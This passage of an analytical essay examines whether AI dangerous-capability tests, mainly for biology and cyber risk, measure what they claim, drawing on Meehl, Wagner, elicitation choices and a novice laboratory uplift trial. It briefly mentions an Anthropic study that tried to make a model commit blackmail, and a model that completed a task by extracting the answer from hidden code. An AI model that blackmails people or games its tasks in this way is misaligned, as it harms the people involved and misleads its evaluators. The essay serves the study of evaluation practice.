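He illustrated the difference with Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. Experienced pathologists examined tissue from 193 patients, recorded a number of features and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a statistical formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival, which showed that the pathologists had observed useful information that their overall ratings didn't capture.

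This distinction helps reconcile the psychologists' findings with Galison's examples of trained readers who outperformed rules. Recognising a seizure in an EEG trace is closer to what Einhorn's pathologists did at the microscope than to their ratings of overall severity. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since an EEG reader also combines many small signs into one diagnosis. Galison's examples also concern early rules, and later methods may succeed at tasks where the frequency analysis of the 1940s failed.

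### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these comparisons depended on known outcomes. Researchers could find out who broke parole, what grades students got and how long patients lived, then score the expert and the formula against the same facts. Weighting experts by their record also requires known outcomes.

Dawes's equal weights can be calculated without outcome data, but without outcomes nobody can check whether the formula works, or whether one of its measures should count in the opposite direction. The 136 studies don't show that experts do better where outcomes are missing. A formula would still be more consistent than experts, but it might make the same error every time.

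Outcome data can also be incomplete or depend on judgment. The Oregon study could follow only students the university had admitted, so it couldn't show how rejected applicants would have done. It also measured success by teachers' ratings, which means the formula was better than the first set of experts at predicting the opinion of a later set.

### The professor with the broken leg

Defenders of expert judgment often reply that experts notice exceptional cases. Meehl raised this problem himself, with an example. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to follow the formula, because it doesn't take broken legs into account.

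Experts tend to see too many broken-leg exceptions, so they overrule the formula too often. Imagine that a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. An expert overrules it 20 times, and in 8 of those cases the formula was wrong. The expert has noticed something real, because the formula's error rate in these cases is 40 per cent, twice its usual rate. But reversing all 20 predictions corrects 8 errors and creates 12, so accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent. An expert who overruled the formula only five times, and was right in four of them, would raise accuracy to 83 per cent. Overruling improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected predictions were wrong.

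Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies of this kind in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and found that clinicians who could overrule a formula generally did worse than if they had always followed it. They accepted that a real broken leg justifies an exception, but it has to be rare and easy to recognise. If one kind of error is much worse than the other, a hospital might also accept lower overall accuracy to avoid it, for example by letting doctors overrule a formula only to keep a patient under observation.

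Galison objects to treating mechanical prediction as the essence of science. He wrote in 2015 that objectivity is one "epistemic virtue" among others, and that it can conflict with accuracy or usefulness in teaching, as in the case of Christeller's crude colours. This doesn't refute Grove and Meehl, whose formulas were more accurate than expert judgment. His objection is stronger where people want more from a decision than accuracy.

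Galison's main example is criminal justice, where many American states have required courts or parole boards to use algorithms. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, led the development of a tool to estimate whether a defendant would commit a new crime or fail to return to court. Her team considered more than 900 risk factors and chose nine. She wanted the tool to inform judges, not replace them. Galison warns that a factor such as a person's address can act as a proxy for race, so somebody still has to decide which factors are fair to use, however well they predict.

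Some of these algorithms are also trade secrets, so defendants lack the advantage that public rules gave the Corps's critics. A defendant can't dispute the weight given to an address if the company that sells the algorithm won't reveal that weight. Galison compares this with physics after the Second World War, when Kodak and Ilford perfected a film that recorded the tracks of subatomic particles. The companies refused to tell physicists what the film was made of, so the physicists could never be fully confident that they understood what they were measuring.

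## Do the tests present prior opinion as measurement?

A published test score is easier to check than a secret algorithm, but it can still discourage questions if readers treat it as plain fact. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Richard Ngo (2024) regarded forecasts of AI risk as basically guesses, with so many adjustable inputs that a forecaster could reach almost any answer. He wrote that such forecasts often end up "laundering vibes into credible-sounding headline numbers", and he feared that safety tests would do the same.

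Ngo was raising a concern, not stating a firm conclusion. The full charge goes further, though it doesn't depend on anyone lying. It is that people who already believe that AI is dangerous, or that their own product is safe, choose the attack to worry about, the task that stands in for it, the answer key and the pass mark. The public then hears a percentage instead of an opinion. If the result is unwelcome, the same people decide that the test was too easy or badly run, and write another.

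### The science charade

Wagner (1995) made a similar accusation against American regulators in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*. She argued that agencies exaggerated how much science contributed to their limits on toxic chemicals so that they could avoid accountability for the policy choices involved.

Her argument starts from what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called "trans-science", meaning questions that look scientific but can't be answered by experiment. To set a limit for formaldehyde in drinking water, for example, an agency must decide whether to count every tumour in its test animals or only the malignant ones. The animal experiments supply some numbers, but the agency must still choose a curve to estimate the risk at doses too low to test, and a factor for the difference between animals and people. A reader who sees only the final limit can't tell which parts came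 from experiments. Depending on the curve, estimates for the same intake of saccharin ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, a difference of about a million times.

Wagner thought agencies had strong incentives to credit their decisions to science, because doing so protected them from voters and judges. But she also thought many officials misled themselves. In her view, agency scientists either kept researching questions that research couldn't settle, or filled the gaps with their own values and called the result science. *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad, 2003) called her thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases". Conrad was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, whose members had reason to welcome an argument that embarrassed their regulators.

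Whether an AI model would help a novice kill thousands of people is a trans-scientific question, because nobody is allowed to run the decisive experiment. The developers' verdicts fit Wagner's description only partly, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed that a score had settled the matter. OpenAI openly attributes its designations to "holistic judgment", and Anthropic attached "some uncertainty" to its verdict on Mythos 5.1. Wagner's accusation fits the indicative thresholds better. When OpenAI sets one at 80 per cent without explaining why, readers can't tell how much of that number comes from evidence and how much from a decision about acceptable risk.

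### Choosing the result

Suppose a developer must make five choices before it can report a score, such as which prompt to use and how to count refusals. If each choice moves the score up or down by 2 percentage points, there are 32 versions of the test. A model that averages 75 per cent across them could score from 65 to 85 per cent, depending on the version, and would exceed a threshold of 80 per cent on six of them.

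Ngo proposes making tests as simple as possible, because every arbitrary choice gives the tester another chance to tune the result. But the simplest tests, multiple-choice question sets, are among the least realistic. A trial with novices in a laboratory is much closer to the real concern, but the organisers have to make dozens of choices about people, tasks and marking. Recording those choices before testing begins, known as pre-registration, allows a complicated test and prevents anyone from picking among the 32 versions afterwards, though the recorded choices may still be bad.

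Critics who think AI companies exaggerate danger have also accused testers of getting the result they wanted. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic study in which researchers tried repeatedly to make a model commit blackmail. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, objected that it is easy to steer a model towards "a headline-grabbing result". That objection has some force against a test of how a model tends to behave, but much less against a test of what a model can do, because a model that completes an attack on a practice network after a hundred prompts is still capable of the attack.

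Negative results are easier to manufacture, since a tester who wants reassurance only has to stop trying early. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives the example of some cyber tests that Meta ran with very little elicitation. When other researchers repeated them with more, performance on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman didn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't given the company good reason to reach that conclusion.

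The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For example, a model with a 15 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.85⁸). Which figure is more relevant depends on whether an ordinary user could try eight times and recognise the best answer.

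These examples show that testers have enough freedom to change a verdict, but not that they have used it to get the verdict they wanted. Google DeepMind's recalculation made its model look more capable, which is the opposite of what a company seeking reassurance would want.

### Measuring the wrong thing

*Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by the computer scientists Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, explains how an honest tester can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can't directly observe how effective a teacher is or how likely a defendant is to reoffend, so they infer these from things they can observe, such as pupils' grades or later arrests. If the assumptions behind the inference are wrong, the number measures something other than what it is supposed to. An AI model's ability to help a novice make a weapon can't be directly observed either, so testers have to infer it in the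 same way.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) assessed it for 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences, using 29 expert reviewers. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent presented evidence of construct validity, and that count was generous because it included papers whose authors suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

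One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers, which are hard for language models. The exam may be a fair test for the students it was written for, because its authors never meant it to test arithmetic.

The percentages don't apply directly to dangerous capability tests, because Bean and colleagues reviewed academic benchmarks, mostly for abilities such as reasoning and programming. Assessing validity also takes judgment. When two reviewers coded the same papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

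Another check on a test is whether it can distinguish the ability in question from similar ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires this for a study to get its top rating for construct validity, and its criteria also include whether the researchers dealt with other explanations, such as memorised answers. Suppose models' scores on two virology tests have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and each also has a correlation of 0.95 with scores on a mathematics test. Both virology tests may then mostly measure how capable a model is in general, rather than its skill in virology. Running the tests again wouldn't help, because a test can give the same score every time while leaving out much of what it should cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

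Defenders reply that researchers can validate tests against real outcomes. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes work at SecureBio to verify AI-written biology protocols in laboratories. This replaces a grader's opinion that a protocol would work with an observation of whether it does. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that an imperfect test is good enough if it is a useful proxy for progress.

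Validation works better for cyberattacks than for biology because testers can largely simulate a cyberattack. In biology, the most important inference remains an expert opinion, no matter how many separate skills researchers check.

### Assuming the threat

Critics also complain that biology tests are built on the assumption they seem to prove. If experts believe that attackers fail for lack of laboratory knowledge, they will write a test of laboratory knowledge. When a model scores well, people read the score as confirmation that AI is removing the barrier. But no score can show that attackers were failing because they lacked that knowledge.

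*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study whose design could hardly have produced evidence against its threat model. Three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make very dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so good plans would have been credited to the chatbots even if a search engine would have worked just as well. Later studies by RAND and OpenAI included internet-only groups, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

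Peppin and colleagues concluded that both the threat models and the methods for testing them were immature. They knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at the later steps of an attack. They also concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. The evidence could not support that conclusion, because small studies that find no significant effect can't establish that there is no effect. Some of the authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers with an interest in the answer.

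Epoch AI was more cautious in June 2025, after reviewing what eight developers had published about their biology tests. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Almost nothing addressed the two barriers that sceptics consider most important, hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. High scores therefore gave sceptics little reason to change their minds.

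Epoch AI suspected that sceptics overrated the importance of hands-on skill, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories. It found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but it thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. These positions are consistent because the safeguards were precautionary, and Epoch AI agreed that Anthropic couldn't rule the capability out.

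The barrier may also lie outside the laboratory. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) reports that most biology tests concern making a pathogen, while experts understand the operational side of an attack less well. The cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 made a chemical weapon but released it so crudely that far fewer people died than might have. A test of laboratory skill would not have identified this barrier.

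The complaint of circularity is therefore valid for question sets, which test whether a model has a skill but leave experts to judge how important that skill is. It is less convincing against experiments with a control group, such as the laboratory trial of 153 novices, in which the models had a real chance of failing.

### Conclusions without reasons

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) suggests asking of any claim based on a test what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog ailabwatch, found in June 2025 that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to show that their claims matched what they had tested.

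OpenAI placed its models "on the cusp" of its High threshold. o3 scored close to the maximum on one of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model just below the threshold instead of above it, or what result would have changed its judgment.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, but published only six multiple-choice results and no human scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the human scores. The model had beaten experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one test the humans had answered a harder version, so that comparison favored the model. Google DeepMind could have argued that multiple-choice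 scores are weak evidence of how much a model would help an attacker, but it had not done so.

The cyber sections had similar gaps. OpenAI cleared its models because they didn't do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, yet one of its systems had solved 70 per cent of them, and OpenAI didn't state what score would be too high. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better on three simulated networks than an earlier model, which had already completed two, but didn't state how many Opus 4 had completed.

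Stein-Perlman's central complaint is well supported, because readers can check the reports for the missing explanation. The evidence for his other claim, that models were substantially more capable than reported, is weaker because he deliberately picked examples of poor elicitation and acknowledged that public information didn't allow a systematic analysis.

Anthropic's 2026 reports contain more reasoning, but thezvi asked what result would have changed the verdict on Mythos 5.2, as Stein-Perlman had asked about earlier models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) makes the same criticism of system cards in general, saying that they rarely explain how observed behaviour leads to a conclusion about safety.

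### Replacing a test once models pass it

The 2024 blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes how a developer can keep postponing a conclusion, because failing each test is taken as evidence of safety, while passing it is taken to show only that the test was too easy. A model passes a test of biological facts, and critics reply that anyone could have looked them up. Experts write questions that a search engine can't answer, and the model does well on those too. They then test it on faulty laboratory procedures, and later on coaching a beginner.

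A harder test is often justified, since the first questions were a long way from an attack. But a developer's estimates before and after a test must be consistent with each other, like those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and this limits how one-sided the evidence can be.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous and an 80 per cent chance that it will fail a test. If failure would lower the probability of danger to 2 per cent, success must raise it to 42 per cent, because 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 42 = 10. A developer that would find failure reassuring must therefore treat success as evidence of danger. If the developer were instead 90 per cent sure that the model would succeed, success would raise the probability only to about 11 per cent, but the developer would have had only a 10 per cent chance of being reassured.

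People who expect danger can protect their opinion in the same way. When a trial finds no uplift, they can reply that the models were old, the participants had too little time or the elicitation was poor. Any of these replies may be true, and newer models are often much better. But someone who would give one of them after every negative result is not treating the trials as evidence.

The blog post proposes working backwards from a test that would convince almost everyone. In its example, a large group of non-experts would try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. The post concedes that people would still disagree about whether drastic action was justified if 5 per cent of the participants succeeded, or only if 50 per cent did. Agreeing on the number beforehand would at least make it obvious if someone later changed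 it.

Ngo suggests a different improvement, using tests that register progress over a wide range. A pass-or-fail test is informative only around the time models begin to pass it. If a test measures how much of a task a model can do, people can watch the score rise and argue about the trend, even if they never agree on a pass mark.

Developers don't always replace a test once it has stopped being useful. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered one set of biology questions valid for ruling out danger, because the scores were too close to the maximum. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's next report stated that the new models were below the threshold on those questions, without mentioning the earlier warning. Replacing a test can therefore be more honest than keeping it, provided the developer explains what the old result now means. The developer should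 also run older models on the new test so that readers can compare them with the latest one.

### What outside evaluators can see

In most of these cases, the developer chose the test, ran it and interpreted the result. Epoch AI pointed out that developers have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find, because finding a dangerous capability makes a release slower and more expensive. It thought readers might trust outside evaluators such as the AI Security Institute, SecureBio and RAND more.

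Outside testers, however, depend on what a company lets them see. Epoch AI noted that they may not get the newest models before release, and that some of their published comparisons left out the models' names. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's own scores when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports didn't describe the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest or how much access they had. Without that information, a reader who sees "independently tested" can't tell how long the testers had the model or whether they used an unrestricted version or the public one.

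Evaluators also need access to more than final scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators can't tell from scores alone whether a test worked as intended, and recommends examining the record of what the model did. An evaluator who saw only that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed a task would not know that it had extracted the answer from hidden code.

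Outsiders may also share the developer's assumptions. Of the four early uplift studies that Peppin and colleagues list, three involved Gryphon Scientific. Deloitte bought that firm in April 2024 and later marked the plans in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4. The overlap is understandable because few organisations have the necessary expertise. But similar findings at several companies are weaker confirmation if the same specialists helped to design or mark the tests. Outside evaluation is a good answer to the charge that a company is judging its own product, but a weaker one to the charge that a small group of experts is testing its own threat model.

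### When is a test open to dispute?

Defenders of the tests can accept much of this criticism and still argue that a test is better than an unexplained opinion. If a panel publishes its task, marking rule and threshold, critics can challenge each of them instead of only deciding whether to trust the panel's word that a model is safe. In Porter's history, railway companies challenged the Corps of Engineers' calculations in much the same way.

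The critics' work supports this defence. Epoch AI could question Anthropic's fivefold limit for uplift only because Anthropic had published both the limit and the control group's score. By contrast, Epoch AI found no information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Companies that publish more about their tests give critics more to examine, so a long list of objections to a company's tests doesn't mean those tests are worse than a rival's.

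But publishing a score is not enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. In particular, no report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would have to abandon its conclusion. The reports came out before the standard, so the companies had not broken any promise, but outsiders still lacked this information.

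An accurate description of a test can still leave out important information. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and disclosed that each question required one correct answer. In the harder multiple-response format that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier format did not show this improvement, and readers of OpenAI's report could not discover it until somebody ran the test again.

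OpenAI made its treatment of GPT-Rosalind-6 easier to dispute by publishing scores with and without credit for refusals. A reader who disagreed with how it counted refusals could see that the model would otherwise fall below the threshold. METR similarly published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. These cases suggest that a report is detailed enough if someone who rejects one of its assumptions can work out whether the conclusion still holds.

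Wagner proposed a related reform for toxic chemicals, in which agencies would calculate two limits, one using cautious assumptions throughout and the other permissive ones, and publish the economic consequences of each. The gap between the limits would show how much they depended on policy choices. An AI developer could likewise report its results under the most cautious and the most permissive plausible assumptions. If both sets of results fell on the same side of the threshold, critics could stop arguing about those assumptions. If not, the developer would have to admit that the outcome depended on its own judgment.

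Some biology results are too dangerous to publish in full. Reed and colleagues interpret the standard as letting a company withhold such details and still meet a criterion, if it explains that they are sensitive and an outside party vouches for them. But Epoch AI observed that companies also leave out harmless information, such as the highest possible score on a test.

Openness can also create problems. Wagner (2005) warned in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality* that when interest groups dominate the review of science, they criticize studies without improving them. A company that wants to release a model and a campaigner who wants to stop the release can each find a flaw in any test whose result they dislike. Published tests therefore also need expert readers with no stake in the result, but in biology many people with the right expertise already work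 for the developers or their contractors.

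## Have test results ever changed what the experts concluded?

A result that changed a forecast or a designation would show that dangerous capability tests do more than restate what their designers already believed. The laboratory trial of 153 novices is a good place to look for one, because forecasters had made numerical predictions beforehand and most expected the models to help.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

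*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

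The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together imitate making a virus, using harmless materials. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The organisers still had to use judgment about the pass mark for one task. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered it because they had given participants only small amounts of one material. They based the new mark on what their own staff could achieve.

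Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

Models did seem to help with parts of the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

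### What nine successes can rule out

Novices' success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. If two more people in the group with models had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

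They had planned for many more successes, assuming rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Four successes in 77 give a confidence interval of about 2 to 13 per cent, which rules out a rate anywhere near 40 per cent under these conditions, as well as the forecasters' median of 27 per cent. The assumed rates differ by a factor of only 2.15, though, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. The trial therefore shows that most novices fail at this work in eight weeks, even with a 2025 model, but it can't show whether such a model doubles the small number who succeed.

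Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up and an extra task, in one statistical model. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true value is in that range. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. Pooling makes better use of the data, since many more people passed a single task than the whole sequence. But they chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. They also warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

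### Who changed their minds

Some forecasters changed their estimates after seeing the trial's result. Parry and colleagues found that the whole group's estimates of outbreak risk fell slightly, and the median among the 15 most accurate forecasters fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. Participants cut their forecasts of whether novices could carry out a full virus-making procedure much more sharply than their forecasts of an outbreak. People who treat the trial as evidence should respond this way, because it measured something much closer to novices' ability than to outbreak risk. The forecasts of outbreak risk also moved closer together, but the trial may not be the only reason, because participants had also seen one another's answers.

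One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result had somewhat lowered several people's estimates of current risk. Joe Torres, another senior author, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. His colleague Luca Righetti adds that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded.

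The developers had a stake in the trial's result. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for the trial, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run it. But their safeguards did not depend on the result. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it was "preparing and implementing mitigations now" even as it invested in laboratory studies. Nine months after the trial was published, OpenAI still designated a new model High for biology. In September 2026 Anthropic released its latest model for general use with extra safeguards in biology. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's leading public model, Fable, passes most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model.

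These decisions are consistent with the trial, which studied older models and could not rule out a doubling of success. The METR post also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. This advice is sensible, but a company that follows it has little left to change after a reassuring result. A trial that found large uplift would probably have had more effect on safeguards than this one did.

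The trial also did not settle how dangerous models are in the hands of more skilled users. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told the Hindustan Times that people with an advanced biology degree might gain more from models than novices do. After testing later OpenAI models, SecureBio still considered the help models give experts with planning a critical concern. This concern predates the trial's reassuring result, since OpenAI had already identified help for experts as a separate route to harm in 2025.

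David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Irish Times in September 2026 that scientists had still not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

Some people took the trial as proof that a lack of practical skill keeps novices from succeeding, while others said the models of 2025 weren't good enough to help. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give a more specific version of the second explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In November 2026, they and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

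They concentrated on how participants chose the components for one of the core tasks, a step that required no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the group with models chose correctly. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had ordered wrong components along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked in their final attempt. Among those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41 per cent.

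So bad advice probably caused some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill. The 41 per cent is a best case, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands, and the others might have failed at the bench even if they had chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes, and concluded that future trials could find more uplift. Correct advice removes one obstacle, but this later check doesn't show how many novices would then finish the work.

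About a week earlier, the SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak had defended a similar view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They think people can learn basic laboratory skills in days or weeks, but need years to develop the expert judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only the basic skills. The trial partly supports their view. More than half of the people without models grew cells, a skill that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. But only 18 and 12 per cent of that group succeeded at the other two core tasks, so learning one basic skill is much easier than combining several within eight weeks.

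Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose history of weapons programmes stresses shared know-how, told the Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The conversations support her point, since Torres describes answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". However, users' inability to spot bad advice protects the public only as long as models keep giving it.

If bad advice was the main obstacle, novices with better models should succeed noticeably more often, but if it was lack of hands-on practice, their success rate should barely change. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial in late 2026. By a rough calculation, a second trial of the same size would detect a gain of 15 percentage points, the METR post's example of a larger uplift, about four times in five. It would be much less likely to detect a gain of 5 points, so another null result would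 be consistent with both explanations.

Computer-based studies are larger or easier to repeat than laboratory trials, but they can't settle a dispute about hands-on laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared access to an unreleased model with ordinary internet access. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams of non-specialists across four areas of weapons risk. Samples of that size would solve Active Site's statistical problem, but nobody has yet run a laboratory trial on that scale.

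### A high score that did not move a designation

According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This comparison was stricter than one that also tested the experts on questions outside their field. OpenAI nevertheless released o3 in April 2025 without designating it High in biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* identifies ChatGPT agent, released that July, as the first model the company treated as High in that area.

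OpenAI's stated reason was only that its models were "on the cusp" of the threshold. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, added that OpenAI was concerned about "novice uplift", specifically help with reproducing threats that experts already understood. On this reading, outscoring virologists wasn't enough to meet the threshold, because a model can answer an expert's question without being able to guide a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

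That would be a good reason to discount the score, but OpenAI didn't apply it consistently. In August 2025 it gave GPT-5 a High designation, which it hadn't given o3, although the two models had almost the same score on the Virology Capabilities Test. The score therefore can't have determined both decisions.

The trial later gave some support to OpenAI's decision on o3, which was one of the models participants could use. (GPT-5 became available to them only in about the last two weeks.) But OpenAI made the decision months before the trial had a result, so the trial can't justify it in hindsight.

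The virology scores may still have influenced developers. The Hindustan Times reports that the results contributed to their decisions to add safeguards. High scores could have made developers more cautious over several months without changing the conclusion about any particular model.

### A cyber result that changed who got the model

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, then the leading model for cybersecurity, until the company could resolve the risks, according to the Hindustan Times. The model's capabilities therefore changed its release, even though no threshold in Anthropic's policy required this. The company had dropped cyberattacks from the policy two months earlier, as Anterola and colleagues note.

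Anthropic had several kinds of evidence about the model, so it is hard to tell which result mattered most. The sequence is clearer for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical only after further tests. People who already strongly believed Astra was dangerous might have reached the same conclusion without those tests, but OpenAI's public position changed after them.

Test results can change decisions faster in cybersecurity than in biology. Jasper Götting, who leads AI research at SecureBio, told the Irish Times that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Active Site's trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months, independently of any one release,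 and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model.

### Learning from a result and still disagreeing

People can take a result seriously and still disagree afterwards. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that a model is dangerous and $E$ a test result. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

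The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose it is 4. An expert who started at 1 per cent had odds of 1 to 99, which become 4 to 99, or about 4 per cent. An expert who started at 50 per cent had even odds, which become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Both multiplied their odds by four, so they learned equally from the test, but the gap between them grew from 49 percentage points to 76.

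With enough evidence, the two experts' estimates would converge. After four independent results of the same strength, the first expert's estimate would be 72 per cent and the second's above 99 per cent, though biology tests are rarely that independent.

The example also helps explain why a result can change opinions without changing a designation. Suppose each expert wants safeguards once the probability of danger exceeds 10 per cent, which is the right limit if missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The first expert is below the limit before and after the test, and the second is above it both times, so the result changes their opinions but not their decisions. An expert who started at 5 per cent would move to about 17 per cent and would now want safeguards. Someone who looked only at designations would therefore underestimate how much people had learned.

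The experts may also disagree about the factor of four. To measure it, someone would have to give the test to many models already known to be dangerous or safe and count how often each kind produced the result. Cyber testers can approximate this by comparing test scores with performance on simulated networks. In biology, nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous, so the factor is an expert's estimate. An expert who thinks written questions reveal almost nothing about laboratory work might put it at 1.2, and after a high score would raise the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50 to 55 per cent.

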